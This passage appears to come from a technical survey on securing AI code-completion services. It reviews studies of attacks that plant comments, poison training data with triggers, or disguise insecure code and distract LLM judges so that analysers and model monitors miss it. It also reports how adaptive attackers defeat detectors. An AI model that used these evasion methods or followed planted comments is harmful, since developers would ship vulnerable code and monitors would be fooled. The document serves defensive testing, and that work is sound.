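Speed is also a problem, because a suggestion has to appear within a fraction of a second. CodeQL was too slow even for INSEC's search, where no developer was waiting. But the strings that Jenko and colleagues selected with their simple rules also produced high vulnerability rates when CodeQL checked the final results. Quick rules can therefore substitute well for a full analysis if the person writing them knows which weakness to expect.

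### Before display, on acceptance or at commit

A later check has more code and more time to work with, but the insecure suggestion has also gone further:

| Moment | Code available | Time available | Response to a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before display | The completion and the prompt | A fraction of a second | Withhold or replace the suggestion |
| On acceptance | The open file and the rest of the project | Several seconds, in the background | Warn the developer in the editor |
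| At commit | The finished change, which usually compiles | Minutes | Hold back the change until someone has reviewed it |

The service can check a completion before it is displayed, and a malicious extension cannot switch off a check that runs there. The main drawback is that a false alarm removes a useful suggestion without the developer knowing. The check also becomes part of the engine that attackers test, so INSEC's search would automatically favour strings whose completions pass it.

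If the checker runs only when a developer accepts a suggestion, it has far fewer to examine, since developers ignore many of those they see. It can search the project for callers of `get_ticket` and underline the query if one of them passes a visitor's input to the function. A false alarm does little harm because the code stays in place. But the developer may dismiss the warning, and a malicious extension could suppress it.

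A check at commit can run on the server that hosts the code, where the extension again cannot interfere with it. It can also find weaknesses that did not exist when the developer accepted the suggestion. If only an internal script calls `get_ticket` at first, its query may do no harm until someone adds `show_ticket` a month later. But by then, fixing the query may mean changing other code that depends on it.

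Many projects do not use these later checks well. Jenko and colleagues cite research showing that teams rarely configure static analysers properly and that the tools explain their warnings poorly. They also cite a study that found vulnerable code from Copilot in public GitHub repositories.

### What CodeQL's 98% measured

Jenko and colleagues checked by hand the weaknesses that CodeQL reported in their experiments and found that 98% were real, yet they doubt that static analysis could reliably stop INSEC. The 98% is CodeQL's precision, and a defence also needs high recall, meaning that it has to report most of the real weaknesses.

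Suppose an analyser reports 50 weaknesses and 49 of them are real. Its precision is 98%, but its recall is 82% if the code contains 60 real weaknesses and 10% if it contains 490. Jenko and colleagues did not measure recall, and if CodeQL missed some weaknesses, INSEC was more successful than they reported. With only 50 samples, the precision could also plausibly be as low as 90%.

The researchers also built each task around one known type of weakness, so they could run only the CodeQL queries for that type. A defender would not know the type in advance, so a general filter has to look for every type at once, and each additional query can add false alarms. An attacker can also choose a weakness that the filter has no query for.

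### The Oxford screening experiment

Munir and colleagues tested output checks as screens that would block any completion they flagged. They used the completions from their attack experiment, where about 6,000 of 7,000 counted as vulnerable. The screens were Bandit, a taint analyser and a model judge, Microsoft's small language model Phi-3.

| Screen | Caught, compared with all five detectors | Missed | Caught, compared with the other detectors only | Missed |
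|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 21.4% | 78.6% | 20.7% | 79.3% |
| Taint analysis | 32.1% | 67.9% | 31.4% | 68.6% |
| Phi-3 | 71.0% | 29.0% | 67.9% | 32.1% |
| All three together | 78.4% | 21.6% | 74.5% | 25.5% |

Phi-3 was by far the best single screen, but it missed about a third of the vulnerable completions. Adding the other two screens helped only a little.

These percentages depend on how the study defined a vulnerable completion. It counted a completion as vulnerable if any of five detectors (the three screens, a set of hand-written pattern rules, and a detector for passwords and keys) reported a weakness of at least medium severity. No one checked whether the weaknesses were real. Because each screen helped set the standard for its own test, Munir and colleagues scored each screen again with its own findings removed from the standard, which lowered the results slightly.

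The second comparison does not replace human judgement. The study does not count a weakness as missed if all five detectors overlooked it, and it counts one detector's false alarm as a weakness that the others should have found. The screens' true recall could therefore be higher or lower than the table suggests.

The result for the three screens together is especially hard to interpret. A completion that all three missed counted as vulnerable only if the pattern rules or the password detector flagged it, so the 21.6% is the share that only these two detectors flagged. A provider that ran all five detectors would, by definition, have caught every completion counted as vulnerable.

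The table also makes it possible to estimate what each screen contributed. If a screen caught a share $a$ in the first comparison and $b$ in the second, the share of vulnerable completions that it alone flagged is

$$u = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}.$$

This gives about 10% for Phi-3, 1% each for Bandit and taint analysis, and 15% for the three together if the second comparison excluded all three from the standard. In that case, the pattern rules and the password detector must have flagged the other 85%, more than Phi-3 caught. Simple rules may have been the best detectors in the study, but Munir and colleagues did not test them as a screen and acknowledge that the rules may overlap with the weaknesses requested in the comments.

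Bandit's poor result is less surprising, because it lacks rules for some common weaknesses. In a test by Yan and colleagues, it had no rule for 5 of 15 weaknesses, including path traversal and unsafe input in web responses. Both are among the ten weaknesses in the Oxford tasks.

Taint analysis caught only about a third of the vulnerable completions, even though the conditions otherwise favoured the screens. The source and the sink were in the same short request handler, so taint analysis did not have to search other files. The planted comments were also not designed to hide the weakness from an analyser.

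In Munir and colleagues' tests on harmless tasks, all five detectors together flagged between 1.7% and 5.1% of completions, depending on the model. The paper does not report false positive rates for individual detectors, but none can have flagged more than the combined rate at the same severity level. At these rates, a developer who receives 500 suggestions a day would have about 9 to 26 of them blocked, some of which might contain real weaknesses. Most of the harmless tasks involved no sensitive operation, however, so the results do not show how often a detector would block a secure database query.

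Even a screen that misses only 29% of vulnerable completions leaves a developer under attack with mostly vulnerable suggestions. If Phi-3 had blocked everything it flagged and raised no false alarms, about 2,800 of the 7,000 completions would have remained, and about 1,700 of them, or 63%, would have been vulnerable. Regenerating the blocked completions would not necessarily help, because if the new attempts resembled the first ones, the developer would see a suggestion every time but 63% would still be vulnerable. The service would do better to remove suspect comments from the prompt before trying again.

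### CodeBreaker's disguised weaknesses

An attacker who expects an output check can aim for insecure code that the checker does not recognise. Yan and colleagues' CodeBreaker attack does this by poisoning training data. The attacker uses a language model to rewrite insecure code until analysers no longer flag it, then publishes the rewritten code and a trigger together for others to train on.

In the main experiment, Yan and colleagues poisoned 160 of the 80,000 files on which they trained a small model. They first tried SIMPLE, an earlier attack that uses no disguise. After one round of training, 154 of 400 suggestions were insecure when the trigger was present, and the checkers detected all 154. With CodeBreaker, 178 suggestions were insecure in the version for evading static analysers, and 185 in the version for evading GPT-4. The checkers that each version targeted detected none of these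 insecure suggestions.

A broader test covered 15 weaknesses, with 50 disguised samples of each. The attack kept only samples that evaded Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code, so these three missed every sample for which they had a rule. SonarCloud and CodeQL, which were not used to select the samples, still missed 99% and 94% of them on average. CodeQL did best on a weakness in how programs verify a remote server's identity, but even there it missed 62% of the samples. An attacker who can test against some analysers therefore has a good chance of evading others.

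GPT-4 was somewhat harder to deceive, but it still missed the weakness in 129 of 150 tests after a second round of disguise aimed at language models. The disguises also worked on models that had not been used to develop them. Of 30 weaknesses disguised for GPT-4, Llama 3 missed 29 and Gemini Advanced missed 25. These models are from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

A stricter judge would raise more false alarms. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 33 of 40 harmless snippets because they contained one of two common Python operations that also occur in the disguised code. A provider that blocked these operations everywhere would remove many legitimate suggestions.

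It is unclear how well these disguises would work in context manipulation. CodeBreaker changes what a model learns, whereas a short planted comment would have to make the engine write unusual code that it was never trained to produce. Jenko and colleagues leave adapting the disguises to future research. Planted code may be more practical than a comment, because completion engines readily copy insecure patterns from neighbouring files and might copy a disguised one too.

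Developers did not catch what the automated checks missed. Yan and colleagues asked ten programmers, six of whom had security experience, to complete a task with the poisoned model. Nine accepted at least one of its two insecure suggestions. The tenth modified the suggestions slightly because of dissatisfaction with how well such tools' code works, not because of security. This small laboratory study suggests that a warning shown when a developer accepts a suggestion needs to point to the specific line and explain the problem.

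### Misleading a model judge

A language model that judges code reads it as text, so an attacker can mislead it without changing the vulnerable lines. *Make a Feint to the East While Attacking in the West* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Flashboom, which adds other code to draw the model's attention away from the weakness. CoTDeceptor instead rewrites malicious code over many rounds, using a reviewing model's explanation of its verdict to choose the next change. The attack evaded detection in 14 of 15 weakness categories, compared with 2 for earlier methods. The models in its evaluation included DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

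CoTDeceptor's designers compare the three attacks as follows. A reasoning model here is one that works through a problem in writing before it answers.

| Attack | Evades static analysers | Evades reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBreaker | Yes | No |
| Flashboom | No | Yes |
| CoTDeceptor | Yes | Yes |

According to this comparison, an analyser and a reasoning model together would stop CodeBreaker and Flashboom but not CoTDeceptor. However, an attack's designers have an interest in showing that it does more than earlier attacks, and the count of 14 categories does not measure how many individual samples a reviewer would miss.

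CoTDeceptor also assumes a different situation from code completion. Its attacker writes the malicious code, tests it and then submits it to a shared project. In context manipulation, the engine writes the code and the attacker influences it only indirectly. Flashboom is more relevant because an attacker could plant the distracting code in a file that the judge reads along with the completion.

Comments seem to mislead judges less than completion engines. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (2026) gives a plausible reason. A comment can directly influence code that a model has yet to write, but to mislead a reviewer it has to override the evidence in the finished code. In the ticket example, a planted comment might persuade the engine to use string formatting, but the insecure query would still be visible to the judge.

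The service can reduce the remaining risk by deleting all comments from the judge's copy of the code. This loses much less useful information than deleting them from the engine's prompt, because the judge does not have to predict what the developer wants next. To counter distracting code, the service could show the judge only the completion and the code that exchanges data with it, which would exclude many of Flashboom's additions. Hiding the judge's explanations from users would probably help less, since CoTDeceptor's attacker can practise on other, publicly available models.

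### Filters in current products

Several companies offer output checks. Microsoft filters Copilot's output. GitHub's code scanning runs CodeQL on code in a repository, so it corresponds to a check at commit. Meta's CodeShield, an open-source filter, applies static analysis to a language model's code before an application uses it.

Tests of whole products give some idea of what such filters let through. When Jenko and colleagues attacked the June 2024 version of Copilot, CodeQL found the weaknesses in suggestions Copilot returned, so any output filter in use had failed to stop them.

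Lyu and colleagues' tests of four products from 2026 support the same conclusion. The products still suggested passwords that the developer had deleted and insecure patterns from test code, although hard-coded passwords are among the easier weaknesses to find with simple rules. Neither study recorded how many insecure suggestions the products had already blocked, so the filters' recall cannot be calculated from the results. To measure it, the makers would have to run the same attacks with the filter on and off.

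## Combining defences and testing them against an informed attacker

A provider can filter prompts and also check the returned code, so that one may catch an attack the other misses. Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan tested such a system in *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (June 2026) and reported how well its parts worked alone and together.

### A system with two layers

The prompt layer examines the request before the model processes it. It has four checks:

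- The wording check gives points for phrases that often accompany insecure advice. Claims of authority and appeals to old systems count three points each, and hints that the code is simple or temporary count two. The threshold is 7.5 points.
- The semantic check compares advice in the context with a set of security requirements and flags advice whose meaning is too far from them.
- The position check looks for a high density of suspicious phrases in the 10 to 50 tokens before the code to be written. In the researchers' experiments, attack text in this zone succeeded in 62.1% of trials, compared with 22.7% when it was at least 300 tokens away.
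- The perplexity check scores the prompt with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and flags values above 150. About 2% of harmless prompts exceed this limit.

The code layer checks the completion with static analysis, pattern matching and taint analysis. It also compares the completion with one generated from a clean prompt and flags it if the two differ too much.

| Component | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
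|---|---|---|
| Wording | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Semantic check | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Position | 62.9% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity | 41.7% | 2.3% |
| Prompt layer | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| Static analysis | 42.1% | 0.0% |
| Pattern matching | 38.7% | 0.0% |
| Taint analysis | 29.4% | 1.2% |
| Comparison with a clean completion | 51.3% | 0.0% |
| Code layer | 67.8% | 0.3% |
| Both layers | 89.1% | 0.3% |

Del Orbe and colleagues do not describe how they combined the checks in each layer, but neither layer flags an item whenever any one of its checks does. If the prompt layer did, its false positive rate would be at least 2.3%, the rate of the perplexity check alone.

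Comparing the output with a clean completion detected more attacks than any other code check, but it would be difficult to do in a real service. In an experiment, researchers can generate the clean completion from a neutral version of the task. A service has only the prompt it received, and it would have to find the attack text before it could remove it to create a neutral version.

The threshold for this comparison can also miss small changes with serious consequences. The code layer flags a completion if its edit distance from the clean one (the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) exceeds 35% of the length. In the ticket example, 12 edits turn the secure query into the insecure one. That is about a fifth of the line, so the insecure query would pass. Two equally safe completions with different variable names could easily differ by more.

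The whole system added 520 milliseconds on average. The prompt layer took less than 100 milliseconds, while the code layer averaged 460 and took more than 780 in the slowest 1% of cases. Del Orbe and colleagues consider this fast enough for use in an editor, but half a second is a long time to add to an inline suggestion. A provider could run the prompt layer on every request and the code layer only when the developer accepts a suggestion.

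### What another layer adds

If the two layers missed attacks independently of each other, together they would detect

$$1 - (1 - 0.733)(1 - 0.678) = 1 - 0.267 \times 0.322 \approx 91.4\%.$$

The measured combined rate was 89.1%, so the two layers' misses overlap a little. The code layer caught 67.8% of all attacks but only about 59% of those the prompt layer missed. If the code layer had caught only attacks that the prompt layer also caught, the combined rate would have stayed at the prompt layer's own 73.3%.

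The two layers probably overlap so little because they use different evidence. A comment's wording has little to do with whether an analyser has a rule for the resulting weakness. The overlap appears to be much greater within the prompt layer. Four independent checks with the rates in the table would detect 96.8% of attacks if any one of them could flag an attack on its own, but the layer detected 73.3%, only five points more than the wording check alone. How the layer combines its checks is unknown and may explain part of this gap. But the wording and position checks both look for suspicious phrases, so a comment that recommends string formatting in neutral terms could escape both.

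The wording check has another gap. As the researchers describe it, the check assigns no points to phrases that justify insecure code by its speed, although such phrases succeeded in 36.8% of trials in their experiments.

An additional check is therefore useful only if it detects attacks that the existing checks miss. The present system misses 10.9% of attacks. A third layer with a recall of 70% would reduce this to 3.3% if its misses were independent of the other layers' misses, but it would change nothing if it missed all the attacks they miss. A narrow check that caught half of the missed attacks and no others would reduce the misses to about 5.5%, despite a recall of only 5.5% over all attacks. Providers should choose the next check by studying the attacks that get through the existing ones, especially since each new check can add false alarms.

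These calculations treat attacks as random draws from a test set, but an informed attacker looks for one that both layers miss and then reuses it. If the attacker finds a comment that always gets through, the system's recall against that attacker is zero, even if its average recall on the test set is high.

### How far the 89.1% can be trusted

The experiments used CodeT5+, CodeLlama-7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in versions available in December 2024. All four are now old. The tasks were in Python and JavaScript, with prompts of at most 512 tokens, much shorter than those current editors send. The attacks were direct instructions, subtler hints and insecure code examples. They did not include optimised strings like INSEC's or attacks based only on renamed variables.

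The false positive rate is very uncertain. Del Orbe and colleagues set aside 560 of their 2,800 trials for the final test but do not state how many were harmless. Their precision figures imply about half, but their figure for the share of unflagged cases that were harmless implies nearly two thirds. In either case, a rate of 0.3% corresponds to about one false alarm. With one false alarm in 280 harmless cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 2%.

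It is also unclear whether the 89.1% refers to all attacked prompts or only to those that produced vulnerable code. The difference matters because only 37.4% of the attacks succeeded on average, and missing a failed attack does no harm. The paper does not report how many vulnerable completions still reach developers, which a provider would want to know. The experiments also used static analysis and pattern matching, both part of the code layer, to help label completions as vulnerable. This may make the code layer look more effective than it is, although a manual review of 15% of the samples agreed well with the automatic labels.

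Some of the attack results are inconsistent. One table gives CodeLlama's vulnerability rate as 12.0% without an attack and 18.3% with one. Another gives rates of 20%, 0% and 20.4% for the three types of attack, which average 13.5%. A third gives rates for five types of weakness, which average 12.9%. The trials were divided equally among attack types and weaknesses, so the three averages under attack should be the same. Depending on the table, the attacks raised CodeLlama's rate by six percentage points or by about one.

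Del Orbe and colleagues did not test the system against an adaptive attacker. They acknowledge that attackers may learn to evade it, and they recommend testing it over a longer period. The 89.1% is therefore an estimate for attacks not designed to evade the defence.

### Why most alarms could be false

As with query monitoring, many alarms would be false even if both rates were exact, because attacks are rare. Let $r$ be the recall, $f$ the false positive rate and $\pi$ the share of requests under attack. The share of alarms that are real is

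$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a million requests include 1,000 attacks, and the system detects 891 of them. It also flags 0.3% of the 999,000 harmless requests, or about 3,000, so only 23% of the requests it flags are attacks.

The share of attacked requests is unknown, so the next table varies it, along with the false positive rate. The lowest and highest false positive rates are the ends of the confidence interval for one false alarm in 280 cases.

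| Requests under attack | Real alarms at 0.01% false positives | At 0.3% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 75% | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 23% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% | 3% | 0.4% |

If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the published test results are consistent with anywhere from nearly all to almost none of the system's alarms being real. Adding more harmless test cases would narrow this range far more than further work on recall.

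Other detectors have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, which is malicious text that a language model follows as if it were an instruction. One detector ranked attacks above harmless inputs almost perfectly, but the share of its alarms that were real fell from 89.3% with nine harmless inputs for every attack to 7.0% with 999.

Precision also depends on which harmless cases are in the test. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compared ordinary harmless cases with "hard" ones, which the detectors flagged more often. With 2% of cases under attack, one detector's precision fell from 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary to 3.9% when all were hard. A test set of simple programming exercises has few hard cases, which for code completion would include a security engineer's warning about old queries, a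 library comment that marks a function as obsolete, and test code that deliberately contains insecure input.

The calculation is more favourable to the provider when requests are tampered with, because INSEC adds its string to every request from the same developer. At the published rates, a developer who sends 500 requests a day would trigger about 446 alarms under attack and one or two otherwise, so the provider could easily tell the two cases apart by counting alarms per developer. This assumes that the system's errors are independent from one request to the next, but a string that escapes detection once may well escape it all day. Counting also helps much less against planted content, which may appear in only a few requests.

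### What happens when the attacker adapts

The most extensive evidence on adaptive attackers comes from chatbots and agents. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against new attacks. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

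Their automated attacks repeatedly score candidate texts against the defended system and use the best ones to produce new candidates. INSEC's search works the same way, except that it scores candidates against an undefended engine. The difference matters because an attacker who scores against the defended system can see which changes get past the defence.

Providers might also use some of the tested methods for code completion. A fixed set of attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of cases against spotlighting, which marks untrusted text in the prompt, but the adaptive search succeeded in more than 95%. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which rose to 96% under the adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues also tested four detectors that screen text for attacks. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three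 and 71% of the time against the fourth.

Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined several detectors, although they give no separate success rates for the combinations. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business instructions, so a stricter detector would also have flagged much harmless text. The team still considers detectors useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

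The 90% figure does not carry over directly to code completion. An attack on an agent can be written for one situation, whereas an INSEC string has to work across many files and leave ordinary suggestions intact. But an insecure database query is much closer to what a completion engine normally writes than a forbidden action is to what an agent normally does. The few adaptive tests of defences for code models also suggest that defences weaken when attackers adapt to them. ASCII filtering had no measurable effect, and CodeSentinel's detection scores fell. Query monitors for image classifiers also failed against attackers who had adapted to them.

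### Stating what the attacker can do

Anyone testing a completion service should first state the attacker's position, what he knows about each layer, and what feedback he gets. The attacker learns more if the service returns an error for a blocked prompt than if it silently returns a harmless suggestion.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model, in which the attacker has its parameters, only its output probabilities, or only the text it generates. The third level is the most realistic for a commercial completion engine. But a provider should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, since employees leave, documents leak and researchers publish their methods.

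Testing with and without this knowledge shows how much protection depends on secrecy. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs an agent a second time with a hidden task to detect injected instructions. The search succeeded in 76% of cases without knowledge of the defence and in 95% with full knowledge, so keeping the design secret would have prevented only a fifth of the successful attacks.

### Attacking the whole system

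Testing each layer separately is not enough, because an attack that evades one may be easy for the other to detect. The tester should rerun the search with every layer in place. Let $a_1(q')$ be 1 if the prompt layer accepts the manipulated request $q'$, and let $a_2(x)$ be 1 if the code layer accepts the finished program $x = p + c + s$. The attacker's success rate against the complete service is then

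$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,a_1(q')\;a_2(x)\;\mathbf{1}_{\mathrm{vul}}(x)\,\big].$$

An attempt counts as a successful attack only if the defences let both the request and the completion through and the code is vulnerable. If the service cleans prompts instead of rejecting them, the engine generates the completion $c$ from the cleaned prompt. The judge of whether the code is vulnerable has to be independent of the code layer. Otherwise, a weakness that the code layer cannot detect would count as a success for the defence.

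The report should give the result both before and after the attacker adapts. Without the second measurement, a defence that only disrupts existing attack strings looks as good as one that stops new ones from working. Wu and Nita-Rotaru took both measurements for models that search code for vulnerabilities, starting from the same attack with and without each defence. Instructions to distrust comments gave limited protection and sometimes made matters worse.

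It is harder to decide how much computing time the tester should allow. Nasr and colleagues argue against a tight limit, since a defence that a cluster of graphics cards can defeat in a day is not really secure. A provider may reasonably care about the cost of an attack as well, and could report the success rate at several budgets. But even if a defence made INSEC's attack string a hundred times more expensive to develop, the string would cost at most $580 on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and could be used against many developers.

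The tester should also have people attack the system by hand. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, whereas the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. For a completion engine, the participants should include programmers who can write a believable comment or library function, because automated searches tend to try variations of what they start with.

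### Including attacks that look ordinary

The test set needs attacks that use plainly worded comments, attacks that use optimised strings, and attacks that use no comments, such as renamed variables and insecure examples. Results should be reported separately for each type, because an average over many easy attacks can hide a defence's complete failure against one type.

A defence should be tested on some attack types that played no part in its design. Del Orbe and colleagues tested on trials they had not used to set thresholds, but those trials covered the same few attack types, so the results are weak evidence about new types. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) instead tested prompt-injection detectors on one set with three types of attack and another with five different types. Cheng and colleagues left out one attack family at a time when setting CodeSentinel's thresholds, and detection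 got worse mainly for attacks with natural-looking names.

Ideally, a separate team would choose the unseen attacks and reveal them only after the defence is final. If the designers then change the defence, they need new unseen attacks for the next test.

### Measuring security and correctness on the same code

A defence can appear to improve security by producing code that does not work. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in three methods for making models write safer code. SVEN steers the model with a learned prefix, SafeCoder trains it on security examples, and PromSec repeatedly repairs the code and rewrites the prompt until an analyser finds no weaknesses.

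Tessa and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the comments in the prompts, for example by turning advice to check inputs into advice not to check them. SVEN's share of secure completions fell by about 13 percentage points from 93.7%, and SafeCoder's fell from 89.0% to 80.6%. PromSec's share rose from 88% to 95%, and it reached 98% when the researchers added useless code to several functions.

Attacks are unlikely to have made PromSec safer. This test used only Bandit to assess its security. Tessa and colleagues then tested the unaltered tasks with unit tests that checked both function and security. CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's outputs as secure, but 60.0% did not run properly and only 13.3% passed the unit tests. One output contained no recognisable weakness but crashed because it treated a request object as a dictionary.

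The paper's main claim about attacks is less convincing. Tessa and colleagues write that the share of code that is both secure and functional collapses to between 3% and 17% under attack. By the same measure, the share was only 7.0% to 15.5% before the attack, and with inverted comments SVEN's share rose from 7.0% to 9.3%. Some of these shares are also higher than the share of code that passed the unit tests, which should be impossible if code had to pass them to count as functional. The study is better evidence for measuring security and functionality together than for how much the attacks reduced them.

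For a completion service, the tester should measure the pass ratio on harmless requests with the full defence switched on, and count every blocked suggestion as a failure. The tasks should include code from large projects, because short exercises contain few of the library comments and project conventions that a sanitiser might remove. Jenko and colleagues tested the INSEC attack this way on 333 samples from RepoBench, and found that it reduced the similarity between suggestions and the original code by 8.1% on average.

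### Reporting recall at a fixed false positive rate

Two detectors are comparable only at the same false positive rate, because either could catch more attacks by flagging more text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* therefore reports the share of attacks caught when the detector flags 1% of harmless cases. It sets the detection threshold on the same harmless cases it uses to evaluate the detectors, which favours them. A provider has to fix the threshold in advance and then run the test on other projects.

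A false alarm rate of 1% is probably too high for code completion, because editors send so many requests. Even at 0.1%, a developer who sends 500 requests a day would get a false alarm every two days on average. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent harmless requests with no false alarms, or about 30,000 for 0.01%. Consecutive requests from one file are not independent, because they contain almost the same text, so the sample has to cover many developers and projects.
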